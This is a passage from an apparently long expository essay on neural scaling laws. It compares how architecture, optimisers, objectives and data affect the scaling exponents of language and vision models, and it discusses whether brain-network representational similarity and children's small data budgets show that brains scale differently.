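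In a more recent theory, part of the curve comes from how language models give their answers. A language model assigns a probability to every next word. When the right word is nearly certain, the model can keep reducing its loss only by becoming more confident, which requires ever larger connection strengths. In a simple version of this output layer, those strengths grow with the cube root of the number of training steps, and the loss falls in inverse proportion to them. The exponent for data is therefore one-third, even without a power law in the data. Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* that this is close to the exponents researchers have measured for real language models.

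If the output layer sets the scaling exponent, we have no particular reason to expect a brain to have the same one, because neurons might predict the next sound or sight without assigning a probability to each item on a fixed list.

### Architecture

Early experiments suggested that architecture hardly affected exponents. In 2017, Joel Hestness and colleagues tested networks for translation, language modeling, image recognition and speech recognition, and found that better designs lowered the error without noticeably changing the exponent. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues compared transformers with the older LSTMs. Sharma and Kaplan describe the two as scaling alike over a large range, with losses that differ by a constant factor. *Foom & Doom 1* cites the same experiment as evidence that their curves differ. Both descriptions have some basis, because the LSTMs did about as well as the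 transformers on the first words of a passage but worse on later ones.

Later studies found more variation. In 2021, Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol reported that transformers improved faster than LSTMs at modelling speech. A year later, Yi Tay and colleagues compared ten architectures and found that the best one at a small scale was not always the best at a larger scale, which can happen only if their scaling curves have different slopes or shapes. Still, according to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), exponents generally depend more on the data than on details of the architecture, and current theory only partly explains why.

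Two recent studies give the clearest figures. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained LSTMs, modern transformers, and transformers without four improvements made since 2017. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with the xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM that has a larger memory and can process many words at once during training.

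| Study | Architecture | Exponent for compute | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | LSTM | 0.067 | 1.6 to 20.5 million |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2017-style transformer | 0.089 | 1.6 to 29 million |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Modern transformer | 0.093 | 1.6 to 29 million |
| Beck and colleagues | xLSTM | 0.047 | 80 million to 7 billion |
| Beck and colleagues | Transformer | 0.050 | 80 million to 7 billion |

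The figures in this table are not comparable across studies. Gundlach and colleagues subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the lowest possible loss, before fitting their curves, while Beck and colleagues fitted the whole loss for these figures.

In the first study, an LSTM needed about 24 times more compute to get the same improvement that a modern transformer got from 10 times more. To match the transformer's loss, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute at a high loss and 29 times as much at a lower one. The four later improvements to the transformer barely changed the scaling exponent.

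These networks were tiny by current standards. The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because each update passed errors back through only 32 words or word pieces, which makes it hard to learn connections across a longer passage. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that more careful tuning at every size might improve the LSTM's exponent. They extrapolate the gap between exponents to estimate that methods available in 2023 were about 3,360 times more efficient than an LSTM. Even with the curve fixed at a loss they had measured, the estimate would fall to about 485 if the gap were a quarter smaller and rise to about 36,000 if it were a quarter larger.

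Beck and colleagues' study is much larger, with 672 training runs on up to 2 trillion words or word pieces. The xLSTM had a lower loss than the transformer at every compute budget but a slightly worse exponent. Each tenfold increase in compute narrowed its lead by about 0.7% of the loss, which is too little to matter over the range they tested. The lead came mostly from the xLSTM needing less compute per parameter, since the best models of both kinds had about the same number of parameters at the same loss. Beck and several colleagues developed the xLSTM, so an independent comparison would be useful. They also cite a 2024 study in which several other designs that need similarly little compute for long texts scaled about as well as transformers.

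These results make recurrence an unlikely cause of brain-like scaling. The cortex is full of loops that feed activity back into earlier stages, and an LSTM resembles it in this respect more than a transformer does. But the older LSTM scaled worse than the transformer, and the xLSTM scaled about as well as the transformer. The older LSTM probably scaled worse because of how it stored and used information over long passages, not because it was recurrent.

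### Growing size and experience together

How a system divides its growth between parameters and data also affects what it gains. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind fitted the loss of language models with the formula

L = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of words or word pieces in the training data, and E is the lowest possible loss. (This β is an exponent for data, not the measure of difficulty above.) With their constants, a model with a billion parameters and 20 billion pieces of text has a loss about 0.89 above the minimum. Tripling only the parameters reduces that excess by about 12%, while tripling both the parameters and the data reduces it by about 28%. No increase in parameters alone could reduce it by more than 40%.

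The curve of a learner that grew without getting more experience would therefore flatten, even if its exponents stayed the same. Human ancestors gained longer childhoods and language along with larger brains, so if brains follow a formula like this one, copying only the increase in size would miss much of the gain.

### The optimiser

Once backpropagation has calculated the gradient, an optimiser sets how much each connection changes. The simplest, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), takes a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest on a small sample of the data. Adam and its common variant AdamW adjust the step for each connection using that connection's recent gradients. Muon, a newer method, adjusts a whole table of connections together so that the update is about equally strong in every direction.

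Most evidence from language models suggests that small differences in how updates are sized don't change the exponent. If they did, an engineer who wanted brain-like scaling might have to copy the brain's learning rule in detail. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) reports fitted exponents of about 0.05 for AdamW, Muon and a modified form of Muon. The improvements were in the offset, with Muon needing 1.55 times less compute than AdamW to reach the same loss and the modified form needing 2.01 times less. Gundlach and colleagues also found little difference between the exponents for SGD and AdamW, although training with SGD was less stable.

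Some studies have reported different exponents, but their fits can be misleading. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) fitted separate curves for AdamW and Muon and predicted that Muon would do worse once models reached 7 billion parameters. With the usual 20 tokens of training text per parameter, the fits give losses of about 2.571 for AdamW and 2.573 for Muon. This gap of about 0.002 is smaller than the typical error of either fit, so it is poor evidence that the curves cross.

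Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, showed why fitting a separate scaling law to each optimiser is unreliable. They ran more than 250 training runs with five optimisers and models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The separate fits gave exponents for parameters ranging from 0.34 to 0.49. But the exponent and the coefficient A could change together and leave almost the same curve, and leaving out a single run could shift both. They got more stable results, and better predictions for larger runs, by giving every optimiser the same exponents and letting each one act as if it had more parameters or more data. This supports common exponents only indirectly, because the method assumes them.

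Results from simplified models conflict. Lee and colleagues compared seven optimisers in their one-layer network. During a single run, Adam's loss followed no single power law, because one part of the error fell with an exponent of 0.48 and another with an exponent of 0.08. But when they tuned the learning rate and batch size for each amount of data, SGD and Adam both had an exponent of 0.34. A comparison of untuned runs could easily have shown a difference in exponents that tuning removes.

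Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, reached the opposite conclusion with networks whose features stayed fixed. On data with statistics similar to language, the exponent for size was 0.12 with plain gradient descent and about 0.31 with methods that adjust for the shape of the data, including a stand-in for Muon. But plain gradient descent had only 2,000 steps at every size, while one of the better methods calculated its answer directly, so the larger networks may have needed more steps. Ramani and Jain didn't test language models. A better exponent would make Muon's advantage over AdamW grow with model size, but they point out that in another study it shrank from about 1.4-fold in small models to 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion parameters.

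### The objective

Much less is known about how changing the objective affects the exponent. A language model usually starts by learning to predict the next word, and its developers may then use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Prediction produces an error for every word, but the reward for solving a problem may be a single pass or fail after thousands of words, so the learning algorithm has to determine which of the model's choices helped.

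Researchers can't easily compare the two because learning from reward has no natural equivalent of loss. A program might earn almost no reward in a game until it learns one necessary move, and then improve very quickly. In 2023, Jacob Hilton, Jie Tang and John Schulman avoided this problem by measuring performance as the least compute that any model in the same family needed to reach a given score, and found smooth power laws in model size and in the amount of play. But their measure is itself an amount of compute, so it cannot show how much ability the next tenfold increase in compute would bring.

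In 2025, Devvrit Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to study reinforcement learning in language models. They fitted S-shaped curves to the share of problems solved, because that share cannot exceed 100% and often levels off below that. Some training choices changed the level at which performance flattened and others mainly changed how quickly it got there, but neither effect is the same as changing the exponent of a power law.

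Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving from conventional to reasoning models helped about as much as using ten times more pretraining compute. Developers train reasoning models to work through problems at length, often with reinforcement learning. A single multiplier doesn't show whether the benefit grows with scale, and this one also includes gains from the extra computation these models do while answering.

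A fair comparison would require training the same architecture at several sizes on the same experience with each objective, then testing the trained models on the same tasks. Until someone does this, the brain's use of rewards is no reason to expect a better or worse scaling exponent.

### Offset, exponent or untested

The table sorts the main features by their apparent effect. "Mostly offset" means that researchers found little difference in exponents over the range they tested, though a small difference could still matter at a much larger scale.

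| Feature | Apparent effect | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Improvements to the transformer since 2017 | Mostly offset | Exponents of 0.089 and 0.093, up to 29 million parameters |
| xLSTM or transformer | Mostly offset | Exponents of 0.047 and 0.050, up to 7 billion parameters |
| Old LSTM or transformer | Exponent, disputed | Exponents of 0.067 and 0.093 in small models, but similar ones in earlier work |
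| Optimiser | Mostly offset | About 0.05 for three optimisers, with conflicting results in simplified models |
| Random feedback or backpropagation | Exponent | 0.040 and 0.071, up to 509 million parameters |
| Fixed or changing features | Exponent on hard tasks | Theory, small networks and the control in the random-feedback test |
| Structure of the data | Exponent | Theory and networks with a known number of inputs |
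| Reward or prediction | Untested | No comparison with the same design, data and measure |
| Realistic dendrites, several learning rules at once, or continual learning | Untested | No comparable exponents |

Changes to a design that already learns well have mostly changed the offset. The larger differences in exponent appeared when a system was bad at something basic, such as assigning credit to its lower layers or, perhaps, using information from earlier in a passage. Brains may not need to resemble transformers closely to have similar exponents, as long as they do these things well. But all these comparisons involve artificial networks, and several features that set brains apart have not been tested.

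### Equal loss with different abilities

Two systems with the same exponent for loss could gain different abilities as they grow, because average loss gives most weight to what comes up often. Suppose long division helps with one word in 10,000 and reduces the loss on that word by 2 units. Learning it lowers the average loss by only 0.0002, which is too little to see on a scaling curve. A model that had learned long division could have the same average loss as one that had learned a few more football scores instead.

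Michaud and colleagues' puzzles show how this can happen. Networks learned each puzzle rather suddenly once they were large enough, and the size needed varied between puzzles, but the average loss over all 500 puzzles fell smoothly. Michaud and colleagues also examined Pythia, a family of language models with between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters (not counting those that represent the vocabulary). The loss on some words dropped sharply at one model size, but on most words it fell gradually over several sizes. The models predicted many words almost perfectly, so most of the remaining loss came from a minority of difficult ones. A smooth average curve is therefore compatible with sudden gains in particular skills, and it doesn't show which skills come next.

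Many tasks also require a series of correct steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task about 12% of the time, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it about 36% of the time. On a one-step task, the same improvement raises the success rate only from 90% to 95%. Two learners whose loss falls by the same amount could therefore have very different gains in ability if one mostly faced long tasks.

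An optimiser can also change a network's internal activity without changing its exponent for loss. *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) measured how the number of independent directions in that activity scaled with network size. For rare words, the exponent for this number was at most 0.44 with AdamW and at least 0.80 with Muon, at every learning rate that gave reliable results. Larger networks trained with Muon therefore used their extra capacity differently, although nobody has shown that this gives them different abilities.

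The problem is harder still for brains, because they have no loss curve, and loss is all that Beck and colleagues measured in the largest comparison of architectures here. Even if we could measure a brain's exponent for predicting the world, and a network matched it, the network could still gain less from a threefold increase in size because it used the extra capacity on facts that brains ignore.

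## Does a match in internal representations show a match in learning?

Because brains have no loss curve, researchers usually compare them with networks by giving both the same pictures or stories and measuring how closely their activity patterns match. This match, called representational similarity, is the most common evidence that an artificial network is brain-like. But it concerns what a system has learned rather than how it learned, and very different systems match the brain about equally well.

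### Scoring a match

The usual method fits a linear map from the network's activity to the brain's. Suppose a network has two units and an electrode records one neuron. A picture of a cat produces activities of 2 and 0 in the units and 4 spikes in the neuron. A picture of a car produces activities of 0 and 3, and 3 spikes. A linear map multiplies each unit's activity by a weight and adds the results. Weights of 2 and 1 fit both pictures exactly. If a new picture, of a dog, produces activities of 2 and 1, the map predicts 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5 spikes. Researchers repeat this for many new pictures, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses.

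The other common method compares patterns of similarity and needs no map. In the same network, the distance between the activities for the cat and the dog is 1, for the cat and the car 3.6, and for the dog and the car 2.8. The researchers calculate distances for the same pairs from the brain recordings and correlate the two lists.

The two methods can give different results. If the second unit's activity were a hundred times weaker, the linear map could predict just as well with a weight of 100 instead of 1. But the distances would change a lot, because the cat and the dog would become almost identical. *Representation Biases* reports that networks represent some features much more strongly than others, regardless of how much those features matter, and warns that this can bias comparisons with brains.

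Brain recordings also vary when the same person hears the same story twice, so even a perfect model could not predict them exactly. The best correlation that any model could reach is the noise ceiling. Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023), in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, estimate it as

ceiling = 1 ÷ √(1 + (noise ÷ signal) ÷ N)

where N is the number of repeats that the researchers average, and noise and signal are the amounts of variation that a model could not and could explain. If there is five times as much noise as signal, the ceiling is 0.41 for one hearing and 0.82 for the average of ten. A model that scored 0.20 on the first recording and 0.40 on the second would reach about 49% of the ceiling both times.

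None of these calculations uses information about how the connections got their strengths. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, found that untrained language models, with random connections, scored about half as well as trained ones. Among the untrained models, those with architectures that combined information from several words did best. A system can therefore get a substantial score without any learning rule.

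### Does the match grow with scale?

Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 vision networks, varying their design, size and number of training pictures. They compared the networks with recordings from four areas of monkey visual cortex, fitting each linear map on 90% of the pictures and scoring it on the rest. They also measured whether the networks confused the same objects as primates do. With C as training compute in units of 10^13 operations, their curves were

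neural match = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

behavioural match = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

| Training compute (operations) | Neural match | Behavioural match |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 10^19 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 10^22 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The last row assumes that the curves hold at larger scales, and Gokce and Schrimpf caution that they may not. The neural match has the steeper exponent but levels off at 0.48, so almost all the later improvement is in the behavioural match. Networks that learned without labels levelled off too. Extra training images helped more than extra parameters.

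Other researchers found that the match eventually gets worse as networks become more accurate. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) compared 135 networks with recordings from two monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a late visual area that helps to recognise objects. The networks most accurate on ImageNet predicted the neurons' responses less well, and one with 84.9% accuracy did no better than one with 74.3%. A later review, *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025), put the turning point on a standard benchmark at about 70% accuracy, where the best networks explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses.

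Linsley and colleagues think that accurate networks rely on features that primates don't use, such as background textures. To test this, they trained six networks to recognise objects while attending to the parts of each picture that people considered important. These networks predicted the neurons better than any others. The six had ordinary architectures and still learned by backpropagation, so accurate networks probably match the neurons poorly because of their data and objectives more than their wiring or learning rule.

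A larger study, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026), found a plateau but no general decline. It used eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people, made with electrodes, brain scanners and sensors on or near the scalp. The match levelled off in all eight, but on average, more accurate networks still matched slightly better. Linsley's team used far fewer pictures (14 for each monkey in the 2023 recordings) and neurons chosen for their response to faces, so the decline they found may be less general. Both groups agree that large gains in accuracy now bring little or no gain in match.

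Part of the plateau comes from the measurement. Gokce and colleagues found that the score rose steadily as they used more brain recordings to fit the linear map, and that nothing else they tried raised the score as much. For four of the eight datasets, their fitted curves would reach a perfect score with enough recordings, even if the networks stayed the same. So a score of 0.5 does not mean that a network shares half of what the brain represents.

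#### Language models

Antonello and colleagues had three people listen to about 20 hours of podcasts in a scanner that measures blood flow, a slow and indirect sign of neural activity. They then predicted the blood flow from the internal representations of language models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Each tenfold increase in parameters improved the predictions by about 4.4%, but the trend flattened above about 30 billion. Using ten times as many stories to fit the map from representations to blood flow improved the predictions by 122%.

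Antonello and colleagues suggest that there was too little data to fit the map for the larger models. The scans provided about 33,000 measurements at each point in the brain. The map had a weight for each unit at each of four time delays, for a total of 28,672 weights for the 30-billion-parameter model and 36,864 for the next size up. The fit becomes unreliable when there are more weights than measurements. The plateau may therefore not be evidence about whether larger models are less brain-like.

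AlKhamissi and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the same number of units from every model. They followed eight Pythia models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, through training on 300 billion tokens. With the number of units fixed, a model's size did not reliably predict its match with the brain's language areas. The match rose sharply early in training, peaked at about 8 billion tokens and then stayed flat, although the models kept gaining world knowledge and reasoning ability.

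The early rise coincided with the models learning grammar. AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that the brain's language areas mainly handle the form of language, and that knowledge and reasoning depend on other regions. If so, the models' later gains might match activity elsewhere in the brain, which the researchers did not test. Early in training, the words the models predicted poorly also tended to be the ones people read slowly, but this link weakened as the models became better than people at predicting the next word.

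In both vision and language, networks become much more capable after their measured match with the brain has stopped improving. These scores do not measure whatever drives those later gains, so a high score is a poor reason to expect that further growth will help a network the way it helped brains.

### What very different networks have in common

*A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024) compared 224 vision models with human brain scans. Many predicted the scans about equally well, even though their internal representations clearly differed. In the 2022 preprint, *large scale benchmarking of diverse artificial vision models*, convolutional networks and transformers scored nearly equally, as did models trained on pictures alone and models trained on pictures with text. Conwell and colleagues suggest that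 the usual ways of linking models to brains may be too flexible, since a linear map can use whichever model features help predict the scans and ignore the rest.

A stricter test shows larger differences from the brain. *Limits to visual representational correspondence* (Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, 2021) compared patterns of similarity in 14 networks and in human brain scans. The networks captured the early stages of processing everyday objects but not the later ones, and they captured both poorly for artificial objects. The results were similar across architectures and training, and adding recurrent loops did not remove the gap.

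Such different models may also succeed because they all model the same world. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this is why capable networks are converging. A photograph of a dog and the sentence "a dog runs on the beach" have the same cause, and a vision model and a language model that both track such causes should agree that dogs are more like wolves than like cars. Huh and colleagues found that as vision and language models grew, the distances between items in their representations became more alike. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the idea to brains and predicts that larger models will match them better. The plateaus above count against a simple version of that prediction.

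In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) tested more directly whether the match comes from features that different networks share. They examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions, or independent directions of activity, in networks with different designs, tasks and training data. The dimensions that best matched human brain scans were the ones that most networks learned. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of these dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain. A network's resemblance to the brain thus seems to come from the dimensions that depend least on its design, task and training data.

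Later studies disagree about how far networks converge. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compared the usual scores with scores from shuffled data, because larger models can look more alike by chance. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), after this correction larger models still matched more closely in which items were nearest neighbours, but the trend in their overall layout of items largely disappeared. Two models might both place a violin next to a cello but differ in how far they place either from a tractor. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove the trend, so whether the whole layout converges remains an open question.

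Shared architecture may explain some of the similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random connections were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), as measured by centred kernel alignment. Some of that difference may come from the measure itself. When AlKhamissi and colleagues used it to compare models with brains, real text and random strings of tokens got similar scores, and it gave untrained models higher scores than trained ones.

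### Why convergence weakens the evidence about learning

A match is good evidence for a shared learning rule only if networks with other rules would usually fail to match. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that a network learns as the brain does, and that if it does, it has a 90% chance of a high score. If networks with other rules score highly only 10% of the time, a high score raises our estimate to

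(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%.

If systems that learn differently score highly 80% of the time because every good learner models the same world, a high score raises our estimate only to 22%. These percentages are invented, but a real case comes closer to this second calculation the more strongly different learners converge.

Conwell, McMahon and colleagues report in *Monkey See, Model Knew* that language models can predict how the visual cortex responds to pictures in monkeys as well as in people. Monkeys have no language, so the match cannot come from learning the same task from the same kind of data.

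Convergence also supports the argument that artificial networks will scale like brains. If different learning rules arrive at the same representation, perhaps the rule matters little and the structure of the world determines how much any good learner improves as it grows. This would fit the theories in which the data determine the scaling exponent.

The evidence for that argument has a large gap, because nearly all the artificial networks in these comparisons learned by backpropagation. The brain is the main exception, and nobody knows how closely its learning resembles backpropagation. The studies varied architecture, objective and data much more than the learning rule. A better test would compare networks trained by backpropagation, by random feedback and by predictive coding, and check whether their representations converged as the networks grew larger.

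Two learners might reach the same internal representation at very different speeds. In Gokce and Schrimpf's experiments, most designs ended up matching the brain about equally well, but transformers needed far more training data to get there than networks with a built-in bias towards local patterns in images. One learner can need a hundred times as much compute as another to reach the same representation, so a match in representations does not imply a shared scaling exponent.

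Experiments can test the learning rule more directly by measuring how behaviour changes during learning. *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?* combined layers from vision networks with several simple reward-driven rules, then compared each combination with people learning to recognise new objects. Unlike a brain-match score, this kind of test can separate the rule from the representation, because it can change the rule while keeping the representation the same.

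### Does a better match go with a better exponent?

None of the studies described here tested whether networks that match the brain better also have better scaling exponents for their tasks. The exponents that Gokce and Schrimpf fitted describe how fast the match itself improves.

Gokce and colleagues trained networks further on brain recordings. In a small vision transformer, this raised the average match with the brain from 0.529 to 0.535 but lowered accuracy from 78.3% to 76.9%. The match also rose and accuracy also fell in two larger transformers and two convolutional networks. However, the changes in match were tiny, and nobody measured how the loss of accuracy would change over a wide range of network sizes.

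Brain-inspired designs have not shown a growing advantage in matching the brain either. CORnet-S, a recurrent network modelled on the visual cortex, matched the brain unusually well after little training. As the data increased, other designs caught up and some transformers overtook it. If task performance followed the same pattern, copying the brain's design would help most when data were scarce and would not make further increases in size more valuable.

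## Does human learning from little data point to a different scaling law?

People learn from much less data than artificial networks do, but the size of this gap alone doesn't establish whether brains have a better scaling exponent or only a better offset. The gap is a common reason for thinking that brains follow a different scaling law.

### How large the gap is

*Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that children in the United States hear fewer than 100 million words by the start of adolescence, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion tokens. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so Llama 3 trained on over 100,000 times as many words as a child hears by that age. The gap between language models and people has grown quickly. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which describes a 2023 contest, put it at 1,000 to 10,000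 times. In 2026, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, put it at 100,000 to a million times.

Even someone who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day, from birth to the age of 80, would read only 7 billion words. Llama 3 was trained on about 1,600 times as many.

But these ratios don't measure data efficiency, because they don't compare how much data two learners need to reach the same ability. Language models know far more facts than any person, and some of their data goes toward learning those extra facts. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern Branwen argues that networks learn about as well as people or animals in many like-for-like comparisons, such as those that give both the same small amount of data. He is puzzled that networks still need so much data to become generally capable.

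### What a count of words leaves out

Children also see, hear and touch things, and these experiences may teach them much of what a language model has to learn from text. Branwen doubts that this explains the gap. Most sensory input is repetitive, and he estimates that an image contains only as much useful information as a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. He adds that blind or deaf people often reason normally, and that training on several kinds of data has not changed networks' scaling exponents much. However, a blind child still hears, touches, moves and talks to people. The evidence from blind and deaf people therefore suggests that no single sense is essential, but it doesn't show that words alone would be enough.

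Children also choose what to attend to, and choosing well can greatly reduce the data a learner needs. Suppose a rule changes at some number between 1 and 1,000. A learner who always asks about the middle of the remaining range can find the exact number in 10 questions, but one who receives random examples will typically need more than a thousand. Branwen doubts that children choose this well, since they may watch one video hundreds of times and often seem to explore at random. But the repetition may be useful, because networks with little data also benefit from seeing it several times.

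It is unclear how much conversation matters for language learning. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites evidence that adults rarely speak directly to children among the Tsimane, a forager-farmer people in Bolivia. It also cites studies suggesting that children learning English benefit much more from speech directed at them than from speech they overhear.

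A child also starts with an evolved brain, while a language model usually starts with random connections. Noam Chomsky argued that children could not work out grammar from what they hear without inborn constraints on which grammars to consider. The genome is too small to set the strength of every synapse, but it could specify an architecture and preferences that make some things much easier to learn. In that case, part of the apparent difference in data would be experience that evolution had already used.

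### Language models on a child's budget

Since 2023, the BabyLM Challenge has invited researchers to train language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The fourth round keeps those limits and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*).

The main grammar test, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability. Bazin and colleagues report that the best model they reviewed, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. Individual people score roughly 90%, and combining several people's judgements raises the score to 96%.

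Ten times as much data therefore cut GPT-BERT's errors from 19% to 14%, an exponent of about 0.13. If that trend continued, the model would reach 90% accuracy at about 1.3 billion words. Children's grammar seems to be adult-like by the age of five, after about 50 million words, so the model would need about 25 times as many words as a child. To reach 96%, it would need over a trillion words, or about 25,000 times as many as a child. Two points are too few for a reliable forecast, but the calculation shows how much the apparent gap depends on the accuracy required of the model.

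Changing a model's design can greatly reduce the data it needs. ELC-BERT, which learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, scored 80% on the BLiMP grammar test after 10 million words. GPT-2, which predicts the next word from earlier ones, scored 75% after 100 million. This is more than a tenfold reduction in data on one test, though it could come from a change in either the offset or the exponent of the scaling law.

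Some abilities barely improve over this range. Bazin and colleagues found that models did little better than chance at judging how to form questions, whether they trained on 10 million or 50 million words. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) also reports that models trained on so little text could not reliably learn a new task from examples in a prompt. It cites evidence that the circuits for this develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Young children can often pick up a new game from a few demonstrations, so grammar scores probably understate how far the models are behind children.

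Making the training more like a child's has not helped consistently. Models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children did as well on BLiMP as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text. Arranging the text from simple to complex has been the most popular approach in the contest, but Charpentier and colleagues found that changes to the architecture or training objective worked better. In the 2025 contest, text-only models generally scored higher than models that learned from a larger model's feedback. This is evidence that richer experience does not easily improve learning, although a larger model's feedback is a poor substitute for a parent's.

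The contest also lets models read the same text up to ten times, an advantage that children lack, and its earliest rounds set no limit. The organisers originally defended repetition by arguing that people can keep learning from their memories, but Bazin and colleagues object that this is an untested assumption about how children learn.

### Learning to see from a child's camera

For vision, researchers can use recordings of what children saw. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) introduced networks trained on SAYCam, about 500 hours of video from cameras worn by three young children. In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2023) trained more general networks on these recordings without labels. The networks learned to sort objects into categories and separate them from their backgrounds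 reasonably well.

Orhan and Lake conclude that children may not need inborn knowledge of objects or categories to learn these skills. The recordings cover about 40 days of waking life, roughly 6% of what a two-year-old has experienced. The networks learned something useful from much less video than a child sees, but they did not learn everything a two-year-old knows about objects.

The comparison could be unfair in either direction. Orhan and Lake note that a child may learn more by controlling what happens next, while a network may learn more because backpropagation is free of biological constraints. The order of the video also matters. *Online Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations and Categories* (2021) trained a network on one child's video as a continuous stream, repeating the 164 hours of footage 16 times. It did worse than an earlier network trained on randomly ordered frames.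 Part of the networks' success may therefore depend on shuffling, which children cannot do with their experience. As with the grammar scores, success after a fixed amount of video can't distinguish a difference in offset from a difference in exponent.

### Spending more computation on the same data

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) come closest to answering the question about exponents. They studied how well a language model could do with very little text but as much computation as it could use. Their main experiments used 200 million tokens, or about 150 million words, which is not far above the number a child encounters.

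The usual approach was to train larger networks on the same text repeatedly. Beyond a point, this made the model worse at predicting new text because it fitted its training text too closely. Kim and colleagues prevented this with stronger regularisation, which discourages memorisation. They used weight decay, which shrinks every connection slightly at each training step, and the best setting was up to about 30 times the usual one. They also trained several networks separately and averaged their predictions.

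| Training method | Estimated lowest loss from 200 million tokens | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 1 |
| Strong regularisation | 3.43 | 2.29 |
| Strong regularisation and averaging | 3.17 | 5.17 |

A data efficiency of 5.17 means the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the result. The last two rows are extrapolated to unlimited network size, and the last also assumes an unlimited number of networks. The best models that Kim and colleagues actually trained were 2.09 and 3.75 times as data-efficient as the standard method.

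They then repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens. All three methods had a data exponent between 0.23 and 0.24, so the improvement was in the offset. The saving should stay roughly constant as the amount of text grows, although each curve is based on only four amounts of data. A fivefold saving is also small compared with a gap of over 100,000-fold, which would take about seven separate improvements of that size to close.

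The exponent for network size did change. With strong regularisation, the loss on 200 million tokens followed

L = 0.05 ÷ N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The exponent of 1.02 is three times the 0.34 that DeepMind found in its 2022 study, so the part of the loss that depends on size falls much faster. But little of that part remains in a large network. At 1.4 billion parameters it is only about 0.035, so even an infinitely large network would reduce the total loss by just 1%.

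Kim and colleagues changed the exponent for size by changing how they trained a standard transformer on limited data, while still using backpropagation. A steep exponent for size in brains would therefore not be enough to show that brains use a learning rule other than backpropagation.

### Is the brain too large for its data?

The DeepMind study also produced a rule of thumb, called the Chinchilla rule after the model DeepMind built to test it. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so for a fixed amount of computation, a network twice as large can train on only half as much text. The best size is a compromise between having enough parameters to represent the text and having enough text to train them. DeepMind found that size and data should grow at about the same rate, with about 20 tokens for each parameter. A network with 10 billion parameters, for example, should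 train on about 200 billion tokens.

To apply this rule to a brain, we need equivalents for parameters and tokens. Cannell's estimate of 2 × 10^14 synapses can stand in for the parameters. A person who is awake 16 hours a day has been awake for about 6.3 × 10^8 seconds by age 30, but nobody knows how many tokens each second equals.

| Tokens per waking second | Tokens by age 30 | Tokens per synapse | Shortfall from the rule |
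|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 × 10^8 | 0.000003 | 6 million times |
| 1,000 | 6 × 10^11 | 0.003 | 6,000 times |
| 1,000,000 | 6 × 10^14 | 3 | 6 times |

At one token per second, the recommended brain size under the rule would be about 30 million synapses, far fewer than a honey bee has. The brain still looks too large by this rule at a million tokens per second, which is hundreds of times Branwen's estimate for an image.

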